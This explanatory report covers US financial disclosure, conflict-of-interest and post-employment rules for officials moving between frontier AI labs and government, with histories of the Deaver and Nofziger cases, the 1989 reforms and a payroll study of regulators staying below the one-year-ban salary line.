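# Cooling-off periods and financial disclosure for officials who move between AI labs and government

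## The US rules on disclosure, conflicts of interest and jobs after government

Congress passed the Ethics in Government Act in 1978, four years after the Watergate scandal drove President Richard Nixon from office. *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes three main parts. The Act required high-ranking officials in all three branches to disclose their finances publicly, tightened the criminal law on what executive-branch officials may do for private employers after leaving government, and created the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes and supervises ethics rules for the executive branch. Presidents from Kennedy onward had already issued executive orders on ethics, and the Act turned many of their provisions into statute.

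People who move between government and the frontier AI labs face the same disclosure forms and bans as people who move between government and banks or oil companies. The frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The government tests these models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), buys from the labs and sets policy that affects them. Movement in either direction, such as an engineer leaving a lab for CAISI or a White House adviser leaving for a lab, is known as the revolving door.

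### Financial disclosure

Senior officials file a public disclosure report, OGE Form 278e, which anyone may ask to see. The filers include the president and vice president, appointees who need Senate confirmation, the Senior Executive Service (the top tier of career managers), generals and admirals, and most political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs. Other officials must file if their pay reaches 120 percent of the lowest salary for GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service scale. The filer's own agency reviews each report, and the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) also reviews those of the highest officials. In June 2026 President Trump picked Michael Chamberlain to head OGE. Bogardus (2026) reported in *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office* that Chamberlain had founded a watchdog group that frequently raised ethics concerns about Joe Biden's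 appointees.

In 2026 it became less clear who had to file public financial disclosure reports. A rule from the Office of Personnel Management that took effect in March created Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career civil servants whose jobs have a confidential or policy-making character. The 1978 Act requires people in such jobs to file public reports unless the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) excludes them, so some career staff faced having to file for the first time. In June OGE recommended that agencies give these employees a 45-day extension while it prepared a regulation on excluding them. The recommended extension did not cover people who already filed on other grounds.

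A filer lists positions held outside government, employers and clients who paid more than $5,000 in a year, and any continuing arrangement with a past employer, such as a pension, a leave of absence or a promise of shares. The filer also lists debts above $10,000, and assets worth more than $1,000 or yielding more than $200 a year, including those held by a spouse or dependent children. Annual reports also cover trades and gifts.

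Filers can report an asset's value by ticking a bracket instead of giving an exact figure. The brackets start at $1,001 to $15,000, then have upper limits of $50,000, $100,000, $250,000, $500,000, $1 million, $5 million, $25 million and $50 million, with a final bracket for anything over $50 million. One official's asset may be worth almost five times as much as another's in the same $5 million to $25 million bracket. For assets that belong only to a spouse or child, the top bracket is "over $1 million".

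A nominee for a Senate-confirmed post must file a financial disclosure report within five days of the Senate receiving the nomination. Other new officials must file within 30 days of starting the job, and departing officials within 30 days of leaving. The annual report is due by law on May 15, though an agency may grant two 45-day extensions. The Office of Government Ethics issued its notice of deadlines and procedures on September 21 in 2026, compared with April 15 in 2025, according to its list of advisories.

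If public filers reported only annually, a share trade could go undisclosed for more than a year. The STOCK Act of 2012 therefore also requires them to report each trade of more than $1,000 in stocks, bonds or similar securities on a periodic transaction report, Form 278-T. The report is due within 30 days of the filer learning of the trade, and no later than 45 days after the trade.

OGE's website has a searchable collection of reports from the highest officials. To see other officials' reports, a citizen sends a written request to OGE or the official's agency, usually on OGE Form 201, with the requester's name and address. The Act gives an agency 30 days from filing to make a report available and lets it destroy the report after six years. It forbids using reports for credit ratings, fundraising or commercial purposes, but exempts news media from the commercial ban. In *Documents Reveal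 a Web of Financial Ties*, Johnson, Roberts and Shaw (2026) published a searchable database of nearly 3,200 disclosure records on more than 1,500 Trump appointees, which ProPublica's staff had spent over a year gathering. At least a dozen of those officials had declined to identify former clients. Filers may withhold a client's name in some cases where a duty of confidentiality protects it, so even a complete report may not name every client.

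Lower-ranking staff whose work could affect a company's interests, such as through contracts, grants or regulation, file a confidential disclosure report on OGE Form 450. So do most special government employees, the temporary officials who serve at most 130 days in a year. Filers list their assets, sources of income, debts, outside positions and arrangements with past employers, but not dollar values. Newcomers file within 30 days, and annual reports are due on February 15. The public cannot obtain these reports, so a technical specialist whose pay is below the threshold for Form 278e could hold shares in a lab and disclose them correctly without outsiders being able to find out.

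### Conflicts of interest in office

The main prohibition on conflicts of interest is section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute; the disclosure rules only require officials to report their interests. Section 208 bars an executive-branch employee from working personally and substantially on a government matter that will have a direct and predictable effect on the employee's own finances. The finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer count as the employee's own, as do those of any organization with which the employee is negotiating a job. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was willful.

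An official with a conflict can recuse themselves, which means staying out of the matter, or divest, which means selling or giving up the asset. OGE can issue a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax on a divestiture. Alternatively, the official's agency can grant an ethics waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the conflict.

Section 208 can apply to officials who barely knew they had a conflict. In August 2023 Tommy Beaudreau, then deputy secretary of the Interior, told the department's inspector general that his portfolio manager had bought stock against his instructions. The purchases included ExxonMobil and Chevron, both on the department's list of prohibited investments. Beaudreau asked for the review on OGE's recommendation. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Former Deputy Secretary Violated Ethics Laws* (2024) concluded that he had failed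 to monitor his account and to recuse himself. He sold the shares four days after learning of them, according to E&E News' *Feds find Beaudreau violated prohibition on oil, gas stocks*, but within those four days he attended a meeting on new safety requirements for oil and gas wells in the Gulf of Mexico, a matter that affected both companies. He told ethics officials that he had proposed no changes to the rule. The Daily Caller News Foundation, quoting the inspector general's report, valued the holdings at about $4,920 in Exxon and $4,880 in Chevron at the time of purchase.

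An OGE regulation would normally exempt sums of that size. It exempts publicly traded securities worth up to $15,000 when a matter concerns particular companies, and up to $25,000 in any one company when it concerns a whole industry. The exemption does not apply to investments that an agency's own rules prohibit, as Interior's did. It also covers only publicly traded securities, so an official with even a small stake in a privately held AI lab cannot rely on it.

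The well-safety requirements applied to an industry and named no company, so they were a general policy matter, meaning a rule, order or plan that identifies no party. An agreement under which CAISI tests one lab's model is a specific-party matter, because the lab is a party to it, as it would be to a contract or a lawsuit. Section 208 covers both kinds, but it covers a general policy matter only if the matter affects a distinct group, such as offshore drillers. A budget plan for the whole economy would usually be too broad. Most of the rules on past and future employers cover only specific-party matters, and much of the dispute about the revolving door is about this difference.

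Under 5 CFR 2635.502, for one year after leaving a company, a new official should not work on a matter involving specific parties if the company is a party or represents one and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. The agency may still authorize the work when the government's need outweighs the doubt about impartiality. A companion rule extends the period to two years for officials who received an extraordinary payment of more than $10,000 from their former employer, outside its normal pay and benefits program, as they moved into government.

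The Interior Department's inspector general cleared Laura Daniel-Davis, a former National Wildlife Federation executive, after an inquiry of nearly two years into her work on Alaskan oil and gas as an Interior official. Investigators found that she had not taken part in any specific-party matter in which the federation was a party or represented a party, E&E News reported in *Interior's OIG dismisses ethics complaint against Daniel-Davis*. The federation's general interest in the subject did not affect the finding.

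While a recruit from an AI lab holds shares in the lab, section 208 bars the recruit from work on AI policy that would directly affect the company's value. Once the recruit no longer holds the shares, both rules allow the recruit to help draft an executive order on AI in the first week, even one that the former employer badly wants. The recruit should still stay out of that employer's contracts and testing agreements for a year.

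### Limits on work after government

Restrictions on former officials go back to 1872. Congress wrote part of the present law, section 207 of title 18, in 1962. The 1978 Act added a cooling-off period, which is a fixed time after leaving office during which a former official may not do certain things. This one barred former officials from lobbying their old agency. Congress rewrote the section in 1989, and in 2007 it doubled the period for the highest officials to two years.

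Maskell (2010), in *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws for Federal Personnel*, explains that these laws are meant to stop former employees from using inside information against the government and from profiting from their influence over colleagues who remain. The laws also address the concern that an official still in office "has his eye cocked toward subsequent private employment", a phrase that a federal appeals court quoted in 1980. However, a Senate committee warned in 1977 that overly strict limits would hurt the government's ability to attract and keep experienced people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* (2019).

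Some duties begin before the official leaves. Section 208 requires officials to recuse themselves once job talks start, and the STOCK Act gives public filers three business days from the start of negotiations to notify their ethics office. An official working on a purchase above a modest size must report a job approach from a bidder in writing, and must either reject it or step aside from the purchase. None of these duties covers an official who only hopes for an offer. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a law school text, reprints a passage in which the convicted lobbyist Jack Abramoff describes hinting to congressional staff that they might one day join his firm. From that moment, he wrote, "we own them". Section 208 does not apply to Congress, but even if an agency official received such a hint, it would not amount to a negotiation.

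The main limits on officials after they leave government are four bans in the U.S. Code's section 207, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. All four concern contacting officials on someone else's behalf with intent to influence them.

| Ban | Who must obey it | What contact it forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific-party matters the person worked on, 207(a)(1) | Every former executive-branch employee | Contact with any federal agency or court about a specific-party matter in which the person took part personally and substantially | Permanent |
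| Specific-party matters under the person's responsibility, 207(a)(2) | Every former executive-branch employee | The same contact, about specific-party matters pending under the person's official responsibility during the last year of service | Two years |
| Senior employees, 207(c) | Most officials on the Executive Schedule, others with basic pay of at least $197,220 in 2026, generals and admirals, some White House staff | Contact with the agency where the person served in the last year, on any matter in which the person seeks official action | One year |
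| Very senior employees, 207(d) | The vice president, Cabinet secretaries and the highest-ranking White House staff | Contact with the former agency, or with any Executive Schedule official in the executive branch, on any matter in which the person seeks official action | Two years |

The Executive Schedule is the pay scale for top federal posts. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists level II of that scale at $228,000, and the figure of $197,220 is 86.5 percent of that rate. Level I, the Cabinet rate, is $253,100.

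The bans on senior and very senior employees also cover general policy matters, which the other two bans do not. A senior official who worked on an AI rule may not lobby their old agency about it for a year, and may do so freely after that. A junior colleague who did most of the drafting may lobby the agency about the rule immediately. But if either of them personally negotiated a testing agreement with one lab, the permanent ban applies, and that person may never represent the lab before the government on that agreement.

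The one-year ban also has exceptions. OGE can divide a large department into separate components, which allows some former senior employees of one bureau to lobby another, though not those who were on the Executive Schedule. OGE can also exempt certain positions when the ban would cause an agency undue hardship in hiring. The ban does not apply to special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year of service.

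According to OGE's summary, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, none of section 207's restrictions stops anyone from taking a job with any employer, public or private. A senior Commerce official can resign on Friday and start at an AI lab on Monday. For a year this person may not call Commerce on the lab's behalf, but may draft a letter for a colleague to sign, explain how the department makes decisions, and plan the campaign to change them. OGE's regulation expressly allows such behind-the-scenes help, as long as the former official makes no communication or appearance before the government. Laws on classified material and trade secrets still apply. The former official may also contact Congress for the lab from the first day, as Maskell notes, because the ban on senior employees covers only contact with the former agency.

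Section 207(j)(5) contains an exception that could matter for people who test AI models. It permits communications made solely to provide scientific or technological information, under procedures that the agency accepts. A former government evaluator now at a lab could use it to explain the lab's test results to the old office, but not to argue for a favorable decision. That distinction may be hard to enforce in practice.

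A few federal rules go further than a representation ban. The Procurement Integrity Act bars certain officials from accepting pay from a contractor for one year after they take a leading part in awarding or managing its contract worth more than $10 million. The statute, as reproduced by Open Casebook, covers the contracting officer, the program manager and anyone who personally decided to make the award. It would stop a Pentagon program manager from going straight to a lab whose large contract he or she ran, but not an official who had only shaped the policy behind the purchase. Lawyers also face professional rules. In the District of Columbia, a lawyer may not take private work connected with a specific-party matter that he or she handled in government, and the lawyer's whole firm must stay out unless it screens the lawyer from the case.

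The effect of the bans on contact depends partly on how many former officials want to lobby in person. The Congressional Research Service studied Cabinet department officials from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, using data that graduate students at Texas A&M University had collected. About 8 percent had registered as lobbyists at some point before or after their government service. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had the highest share at 18 percent, and the Justice Department had the lowest at 1 percent. These figures leave out anyone who advised a company without registering as a lobbyist, work that section 207 permits, so they don't capture all movement between government and industry.

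Prosecutors have seldom used the ban on senior employees. The Office of Government Ethics' index of cases from its annual surveys has seven entries under this ban since 1990, the latest from the survey for 2013. There could be few cases because most former officials comply or because violations are rarely detected, and the index doesn't show which.

### Presidential ethics pledges

Since 1993, four presidents have tried to close some of these gaps with executive orders that require appointees to sign an ethics pledge. A pledge binds its signer by contract, but a president can cancel it at any time. Pledges have usually covered political appointees, so most career staff, including technical experts, have never signed one.

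Bill Clinton's order of January 1993 barred senior appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years. Clinton revoked it on December 28, 2000, about three weeks before leaving office, so only the statutory limits still applied to his former officials. George W. Bush issued a memorandum on the existing rules but no pledge. Barack Obama's order of January 2009 barred new appointees for two years from working on specific-party matters involving a former employer, double the ordinary period. Appointees who left could not lobby the administration for the rest of its time in office, and senior ones had a cooling-off period of two years instead of one.

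Donald Trump replaced that pledge on January 28, 2017. His version restored a five-year ban on lobbying one's former agency and kept the two-year rule on former employers. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General found that a senior political employee had broken the two-year rule by communicating one-on-one with a former employer, and by helping to choose members for two councils when that employer had applicants among the candidates. The pledge allowed such communications only at meetings open to all interested parties. The ordinary impartiality rule does not ban private conversations about general policy.

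Trump revoked the pledge, including its five-year ban, in his last hours in office. The Federal Register's *Revocation of Executive Order 13770* (2021) released current and former employees from their commitments at noon on January 20, 2021. Courthouse News (2021) noted that he had proudly adopted the ban four years earlier. Both presidents who promised a five-year ban, Clinton and Trump, canceled it before any of their appointees had completed it, except for those who left early in Clinton's first term.

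Joe Biden issued the next pledge the same day, in the White House's *Ethics Commitments by Executive Branch Personnel* (2021). It extended senior appointees' cooling-off period to two years and, for one year, restricted them from helping others behind the scenes with lobbying they could not do themselves. The second provision addressed the largest gap in section 207. The pledge also prohibited "golden parachutes", payments from a company as a reward for entering government. Any recruit leaving a lab with valuable equity would need to ask whether the ban covered it.

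When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's pledge and did not replace it. He had promised in a 2023 video to ban officials from taking jobs at companies they regulate. In *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets "revolving door" restrictions lapse*, Headley (2026) reported that the White House did not say whether new limits would come when asked. Headley also cited the Campaign Legal Center, a group that tracks lobbying, which listed 21 former lobbyists in senior posts at agencies that oversee issues relevant to at least one of their former clients. Trump's 2017 pledge would have barred them for two years from participating in matters on which they had recently lobbied.

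No ethics pledge appears to be in force in December 2026. By November 30, the Office of Government Ethics had issued advisories on pay thresholds, gifts, filing dates and ethics agreements, but none that announced a new pledge or explained how to apply one. An appointee who arrives from an AI lab now must stay out of that lab's contracts for one year instead of two. A senior appointee who leaves for a lab may advise it from the first day on how to lobby the appointee's old agency.

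## Michael Deaver and Lyn Nofziger: the lobbying ban in court

Michael Deaver and Lyn Nofziger, who both worked in Ronald Reagan's White House, are the best-known people prosecutors have pursued over lobbying their old agency. Prosecutors never charged Deaver with illegal lobbying, and an appeals court threw out Nofziger's conviction for it.

### How Congress softened the ban in 1979

The 1978 Act placed two new restrictions on senior officials, which then mostly meant people at grade GS-17 or above. One was the one-year ban on contacting their former agency. The other made it a felony for them, for two years after they left, to help anyone else represent a client before the government on a matter that had been under their responsibility in their last year of service. Advice given privately in the former official's own office would have counted as help. Both restrictions applied to people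 who left after July 1, 1979.

Agencies had objected while the bill was in Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pointed out that young lawyers joined it to learn securities law, and that nobody could practice in that field afterward without dealing with the Commission. The House Armed Services Committee worried about losing scientists who advised the Pentagon and also worked for its contractors. The House still passed the final bill by 370 votes to 23. One person told the law professor Thomas Morgan that there was "no political benefit to be had in opposing this kind of legislation".

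Morgan (1980), in *Appropriate Limits on Participation by a Former Agency Official*, describes how quickly that support weakened. In the months before the law took effect, a significant number of high-level officials suggested they might resign to avoid it. Three of them, former college administrators then working at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, feared they would have little to do back on campus if they could not help their academic departments handle government grants. Morgan does not give a count of officials who actually left.

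In February 1979 the leaders of the committees responsible for the Act wrote to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) about a "misunderstanding". They said the two-year provision covered only matters in which the official had been personally and substantially involved. Morgan found no support for this in the statute and little in the legislative record. In April OGE published a narrow reading of the provision, and the Senate passed a bill to match it less than a week later. President Carter signed the amendments in June, less than two weeks before the provision was due to take effect.

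The amended law prohibited assistance only "by personal presence" at an appearance before the government, so former officials could help behind the scenes, as they generally still can. Congress had outlawed such help for senior officials in 1978 but legalized it again before the ban took effect. The amendments also lifted the one-year ban for people who went to work for universities and similar nonprofit bodies, and ended automatic coverage for one- and two-star generals. Some House members tried and failed to delete the one-year ban altogether.

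In 1979 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies work, recommended that agencies enforce section 207 mainly through administrative penalties and that prosecutors handle only the "clear cut and egregious violations". It reasoned that the line between permitted and forbidden conduct was too fine for fair criminal enforcement in most cases. It called the one-year ban itself a reasonable compromise.

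### Deaver and the divided White House

Deaver had worked for Reagan since 1966 and was deputy chief of staff until May 10, 1985, when he left to set up a lobbying firm. His clients included Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Puerto Rico, the airline TWA and the tobacco company Philip Morris, according to the Reagan Library's *Deaver, Michael Investigation*. He kept his White House pass and still received the president's confidential daily schedule. In early 1986 he boasted, "There's no question I've got as good access as anybody in town."

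Canada hired Deaver in July 1985, two months after he resigned, for $105,000 a year. It wanted the United States to reduce the industrial pollution that caused acid rain, a subject he knew from the White House. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that he had attended at least 15 White House meetings on acid rain. Two other former White House officials told GAO investigators that he had supported having each country appoint a special envoy on the problem. On October 25, 1985, he had breakfast at a New York club with Canadian officials and the American envoy, Drew Lewis. The envoys later recommended a five-year, $5 billion program, and Reagan reversed his position and endorsed it.

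GAO told a House subcommittee that the breakfast might have broken three parts of section 207, as the Los Angeles Times' *GAO Also Urges Probe of Deaver* reported:

- Deaver had worked personally and substantially on acid rain, so the permanent ban might apply. GAO considered his mere presence at the meeting a form of assistance to Canada.
- The subject had been under his general supervision and was pending when he left, which might bring in the two-year ban.
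- Lewis was a presidential appointee who received White House money and staff support, so meeting him might count as contacting the White House within a year.

Deaver denied speaking to any American official on Canada's behalf. Some people at the breakfast told GAO that he had not discussed the substance of the envoys' report and cared mainly about when it would come out. His lawyer, Herbert Miller, said GAO had raised only the possibility of violations. GAO also looked into rumors that Deaver had discussed the Canadian job while still in office, but found no evidence for them.

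In May 1986 a panel of judges appointed Whitney North Seymour Jr. as independent counsel, a type of prosecutor that the 1978 Act had created so that the Justice Department would not have to investigate its own administration. In March 1987 Seymour obtained an indictment of Deaver on five counts of perjury, all about his testimony to Congress and a grand jury.

George Shultz, the secretary of state, testified at the trial that Deaver had visited him at the State Department after leaving office to lobby for a Puerto Rican tax break, which contradicted what Deaver had told the grand jury. The one-year ban did not forbid the visit, since Deaver had never worked for the State Department, but lying about it under oath was still a crime.

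The defense argued that alcoholism had impaired Deaver's memory, but it called no witnesses. The Harvard Crimson's *District Court Convicts Deaver of Perjury* (1987) reports that on December 16, 1987, the jury convicted him of lying twice to the grand jury and once to the House subcommittee, and acquitted him on the other two counts. The judge suspended a three-year prison term, fined him $100,000 and ordered 1,500 hours of community service. Deaver maintained his innocence afterward, calling it "a very fair sentence, if I had been guilty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaver Gets $100,000 Fine, Probation and Charity Duty*.

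One reason Seymour did not charge Deaver with illegal lobbying was that the ban no longer covered the whole White House. He complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Influence Peddling Grows, Deaver Prosecutor Charges* that a former presidential aide could lobby the National Security Council or the Office of Management and Budget because the law treated them as separate agencies.

GAO's *Ethics Regulations* (1987) describes how OGE came to treat the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff and the president's budget, security and science offices, as nine separate agencies. OGE's power to divide a department rested on the theory that a former official has little influence over a truly separate bureau. In March 1981 OGE told the Reagan White House that the Executive Office was a single agency. In December 1982 the president's counsel asked OGE to split it into nine.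 OGE agreed three months later without explanation, although the arguments resembled the ones it had rejected in 1981.

The nine units were not obviously separate. The Office of Administration provided support services to almost all the others, and the vice president's office counted as distinct from the National Security Council even though the vice president was a member of the council. After the split, only the former heads of the nine units were barred from lobbying the entire Executive Office for a year. Deaver had been a deputy in one unit, the White House Office. He met the budget director about a pending issue within a year of leaving, but under OGE's ruling the budget office was a different agency.

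OGE had been just as casual elsewhere. By November 1986 it had approved 81 such divisions across the government, and GAO found no file showing the basis for any of them. A four-person office in the National Credit Union Administration counted as a separate agency, while the Department of Agriculture, which had roughly 200 times as many employees as the Administration, had not been divided because it had never asked to be.

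The split doesn't fully explain Seymour's choice, however. GAO thought that Lewis belonged to the White House for the purposes of the ban, and the two longer bans did not depend on how OGE divided the Executive Office. But the longer bans cover only specific-party matters, and a defense lawyer could have argued that acid rain was a general policy matter. The witnesses from the breakfast also gave prosecutors little evidence that Deaver had tried to influence Lewis. When the defense said that a real lobbying offense would have led to a lobbying charge, Seymour gave a second explanation, which the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics, Law and Deaver* quoted: "Mr. Deaver lied to the grand jury. He blocked the investigation."

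### Nofziger and the word "knowingly"

Nofziger, Reagan's political director, left the White House in January 1982, more than a year before OGE divided it. Within a year of leaving, he lobbied top White House aides for three clients. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Nofziger Gets 90 Days, Is Fined $30,000*, he sought an engine contract for Wedtech, a New York defense contractor; funding for an airplane made by Fairchild Republic; and, for a maritime union, the use of civilian crews on naval ships.

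Another independent counsel, James McKay, charged Nofziger under the one-year ban itself. On February 11, 1988, a jury convicted Nofziger on three counts and acquitted him on a fourth. It also acquitted his business partner, Mark Bragg, of aiding him. The Harvard Crimson reported that the jurors took about six hours and said they had no trouble finding evidence of influence-peddling. Nofziger was the first former high official convicted under the Act's revolving-door provisions, which he called a "lousy law". He received 90 days in prison and a $30,000 fine.

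His appeal turned on what he had to know for his lobbying to be a crime. Reduced to its main parts, the one-year ban applied to a former senior official who

1. "knowingly acts as agent or attorney" for someone else in an appearance before the former agency, or
2. "with the intent to influence, makes any oral or written communication" to that agency for someone else,
3. about a particular matter that was pending before the agency, or in which the agency had "a direct and substantial interest".

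The word "knowingly" appears in the first part of the provision, and the statute did not make clear whether it also applied to the rest. If it applied only to the first part, prosecutors had to show that Nofziger wrote to or called the White House and meant to influence it. If it applied to the whole provision, they also had to show that he knew the facts in the third part, such as the White House's interest in an engine contract or in the crews of naval ships.

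In 1989 the appeals court voted two to one for the broader reading. The government had to prove that Nofziger knew all the facts that made his conduct criminal, and it had offered no evidence that he did, according to the Deseret News' *Conviction of Ex-White House Aide Overturned*. The majority relied on the principle that courts should resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Judge Edwards, dissenting in *United States v. Franklyn C. Nofziger*, wrote that "there is no ambiguity to resolve" and that his colleagues had "labored mightily" to find one.

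The court's decision concerned Nofziger's state of mind, and it did not find that he had stayed away from his former colleagues. The ruling made future cases harder to prove. White House aides leave with a good idea of what interests the White House, but prosecutors would now need evidence of what an aide knew about each matter.

The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978* puts the cost of Seymour's investigation at $1.55 million and McKay's at $2.8 million, though McKay's also covered Attorney General Edwin Meese. Of the 20 such investigations before the independent counsel law expired in 1999, only two led to a lasting conviction or guilty plea for the official who was the main subject. Deaver was convicted of perjury, and the former housing secretary Henry Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and was later pardoned.

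### What the Ethics Reform Act of 1989 changed

Congress had begun to reconsider the ban while Seymour was still investigating. Kruger (1986), a White House lawyer, noted in *Integrity in Post-Employment Act of 1986* that the Senate Judiciary Committee adopted a bill in June 1986 that would have extended the ban down one grade, to GS-16. Congress made the major revision in the Ethics Reform Act of 1989, passed a few months after Nofziger won his appeal.

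The revised law dealt with the problem in Nofziger's case by removing the facts that were hardest to prove. The one-year ban now applies to anyone who "knowingly makes, with the intent to influence," a communication or appearance on a matter in which the person seeks official action. "Knowingly" clearly covers letters and calls, so prosecutors must still prove knowledge, but a former official who asks an old colleague for a decision can hardly claim not to know that he is seeking one. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the agency had a direct and substantial interest in the matter, or that the former official knew of that interest.

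Congress also closed the gap that had helped Deaver. OGE can still divide large departments into separate agencies for the purposes of the lobbying ban, but section 207 now forbids it to divide the Executive Office of the President. So a senior official who leaves the White House science office, which works on AI policy, may not lobby the National Security Council or the budget office for a year.

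Another provision bars former senior officials, for one year, from representing foreign governments before the US government, or advising them, with intent to influence US decisions. It is one of the few parts of section 207 that restrict behind-the-scenes help. Under that rule, Deaver's Canadian contract would have been a legal problem from the day he signed it, and prosecutors would not have needed to decide which agency Drew Lewis belonged to.

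GAO observed in 1986 that no post-employment statute covered former members of Congress or their staff. The 1989 Act imposed a one-year post-employment ban on members and senior staff. *Ethics in Government* (1991) explains that the Act also put financial disclosure for all three branches under a single title.

A new section 216 of the criminal code, "Penalties and injunctions", also revised the punishments for violating section 207 and related conflict-of-interest laws, according to a Department of Justice brief. Violations of section 207 now carry the same prison terms as violations of section 208. The government can also sue for a civil penalty, which requires a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction. This partly matched what the Administrative Conference had advised ten years earlier.

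### Few prosecutions, and two explanations

The clearer text led to few cases under the one-year ban, and OGE's index lists none after the survey for 2013. Richard Olson, a former ambassador to Pakistan, was convicted under the rule on foreign governments. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to helping Qatar influence US policy within a year of his retirement, and to making a false statement. A judge sentenced him to probation in 2023.

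The small number of cases could mean that former officials obey the law. Figures that Morgan collected from the 1970s support this. Between 1974 and 1978, the SEC lost 604 people who would have had to file a notice if they appeared before it within two years of leaving. By early 1979 only 182 of them, about 30 percent, had filed one, though the most recent leavers still had time. A Senate committee also found it "rather unusual" for former regulators to appear in person before their old agencies.

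A study by the campaign group Common Cause gave a different impression. Of 28 former government employees whose moves to regulated companies or their law firms had been in the press, at least 20 had personally contacted their old agencies. But people who make the news are not a fair sample, and many of those contacts were probably legal. Neither set of figures measures violations, and both predate the present law.

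Violations could also go unnoticed, since a private phone call between former colleagues leaves little trace. Even new jobs were hard to track. In 1978 GAO tried to find out how many officials went to work for companies they had dealt with, and concluded that no reliable information existed. Agencies generally had no power to ask departing employees where they were going. Several required some officials to report this, but GAO found those rules largely unenforced.

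The other explanation is that the law forbids little of what a new employer wants. In *The Revolving Door*, Saurack (1998) quotes a lobbyist who described his product as "the returned phone call". The one-year ban temporarily takes that away from a former senior official but still allows the official to give advice. GAO's *Walter C. Lenahan's Compliance With Ethics Laws* (1986) gives an example from the same period as Deaver's lobbying. Lenahan had left the Commerce Department and was advising his new firm's clients on matters he had handled at the department. GAO preliminarily found that this did not violate the post-employment laws. It was more concerned that he might have discussed jobs with three companies while taking part in trade negotiations that affected them.

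A former official's colleagues can also contact the agency for clients. Nine lawyers at the firm of William Ruckelshaus, the former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, contacted that agency at least 178 times over eighteen months in the 1970s. The Senate committee found that most of the contacts were routine, such as requests for public reports and hearing dates. Still, a firm with that much business at an agency loses little if one partner can't contact it for a year.

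Much of this work doesn't appear in lobbying registers. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person who spends less than 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to register as that client's lobbyist. A former official who mostly gives strategic advice can stay below that threshold.

The two explanations can both be true. A former official can easily obey the ban when a colleague can speak to the agency instead. On that view, most former officials do comply, but their compliance is weak evidence that the ban reduces a company's influence. Deaver and Nofziger got into trouble partly because they sold their own access to Reagan's White House, which no colleague could have supplied.

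## The salary line for the one-year ban: how regulators respond to limits on later jobs

Payroll records make it possible to study officials who are still in office, whereas prosecutions and lobbying registers only cover what people did after they left. This is because, for most civil servants, the one-year ban on contacting a former agency depends on basic pay. In 2021, those who earned $172,400 or more had to wait a year before contacting old colleagues for a client, while those who earned less could do so the day after they left. If officials care about what they can do after leaving, some of them can be expected to try to stay under the line.

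*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that some officials at 33 federal agencies hold down their own pay to stay below the salary line for the one-year ban. It also concludes that the prospect of a later job makes regulators more lenient. The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on leniency, and several other studies have found that regulators who go on to private jobs are tougher than their colleagues.

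### Counting the people just below the line

The three researchers used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain 21.9 million payroll records for 2004 to 2021. Each record gives one employee's agency, occupation and salary in one year, so most people appear many times. The researchers could follow about 2.85 million individuals by name.

Only 2.2 percent of the records are above the salary line. Bonuses and the supplement for expensive cities don't count toward it. The top basic salary at GS-15 is $23,000 to $29,000 below the line, so staff on the ordinary civil service scale can't cross it without moving to another pay scale. Some agencies, such as the SEC, have their own scales.

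The method, which economists call bunching estimation, has four steps:

1. Sort an agency's staff into salary bins $1,000 wide, up to $100,000 on either side of the line.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bins, leaving out those close to the line. The curve estimates how many people would earn each salary if the line did not exist. It also allows for the clusters that form at the top of each pay grade, where people wait for promotion.
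3. Compare the curve with the real numbers. If people are holding down their pay, there will be too many of them in the last $5,000 below the line and too few above it.
4. Measure how far above the line the shortage extends. If it extends $10,000, some people are giving up as much as $10,000 a year.

The size of the shortage gives a second estimate. If the curve predicts 100 people in the affected range above the line and the agency has only 60, then 40 percent of the people expected in that range have stayed below the line.

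Of the 166 agencies with enough data, 33 had a statistically significant cluster. These are the estimates for some of the best-known ones, in 2022 dollars:

| Agency | Most that staff give up per year | Share who stay below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | $22,000 | 36% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | $16,000 | 75% |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | $10,000 | 19% |
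| Department of Commerce | $5,000 | 100% |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | $5,000 | 24% |
| Internal Revenue Service | $4,000 | 33% |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | $1,000 | 100% |

Averaged across all 33 agencies, the largest sacrifice is $6,388, and 49.8 percent of the regulators who would otherwise earn slightly more than the line accept lower pay to stay below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues summarize this as half of the regulators accepting a pay cut of 7.4 percent, but they don't mean half of all staff. Only 4.3 percent of the employees they could track at these agencies were ever within $5,000 below the line. The 7.4 percent is the sacrifice as a share of the average salary at the agency. As a share of the line itself, about $185,000 in 2022 dollars, it is 3.5 percent.

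The shares are also very rough. The standard error for the SEC's share appears to be almost as large as the estimate. With a slightly more flexible curve, the average share fell to 27.8 percent, the Internal Revenue Service dropped off the list and the Department of Veterans Affairs joined it. The evidence that the clusters exist is stronger than the evidence for their size, since a false salary line $20,000 lower produced significant clusters at only two agencies.

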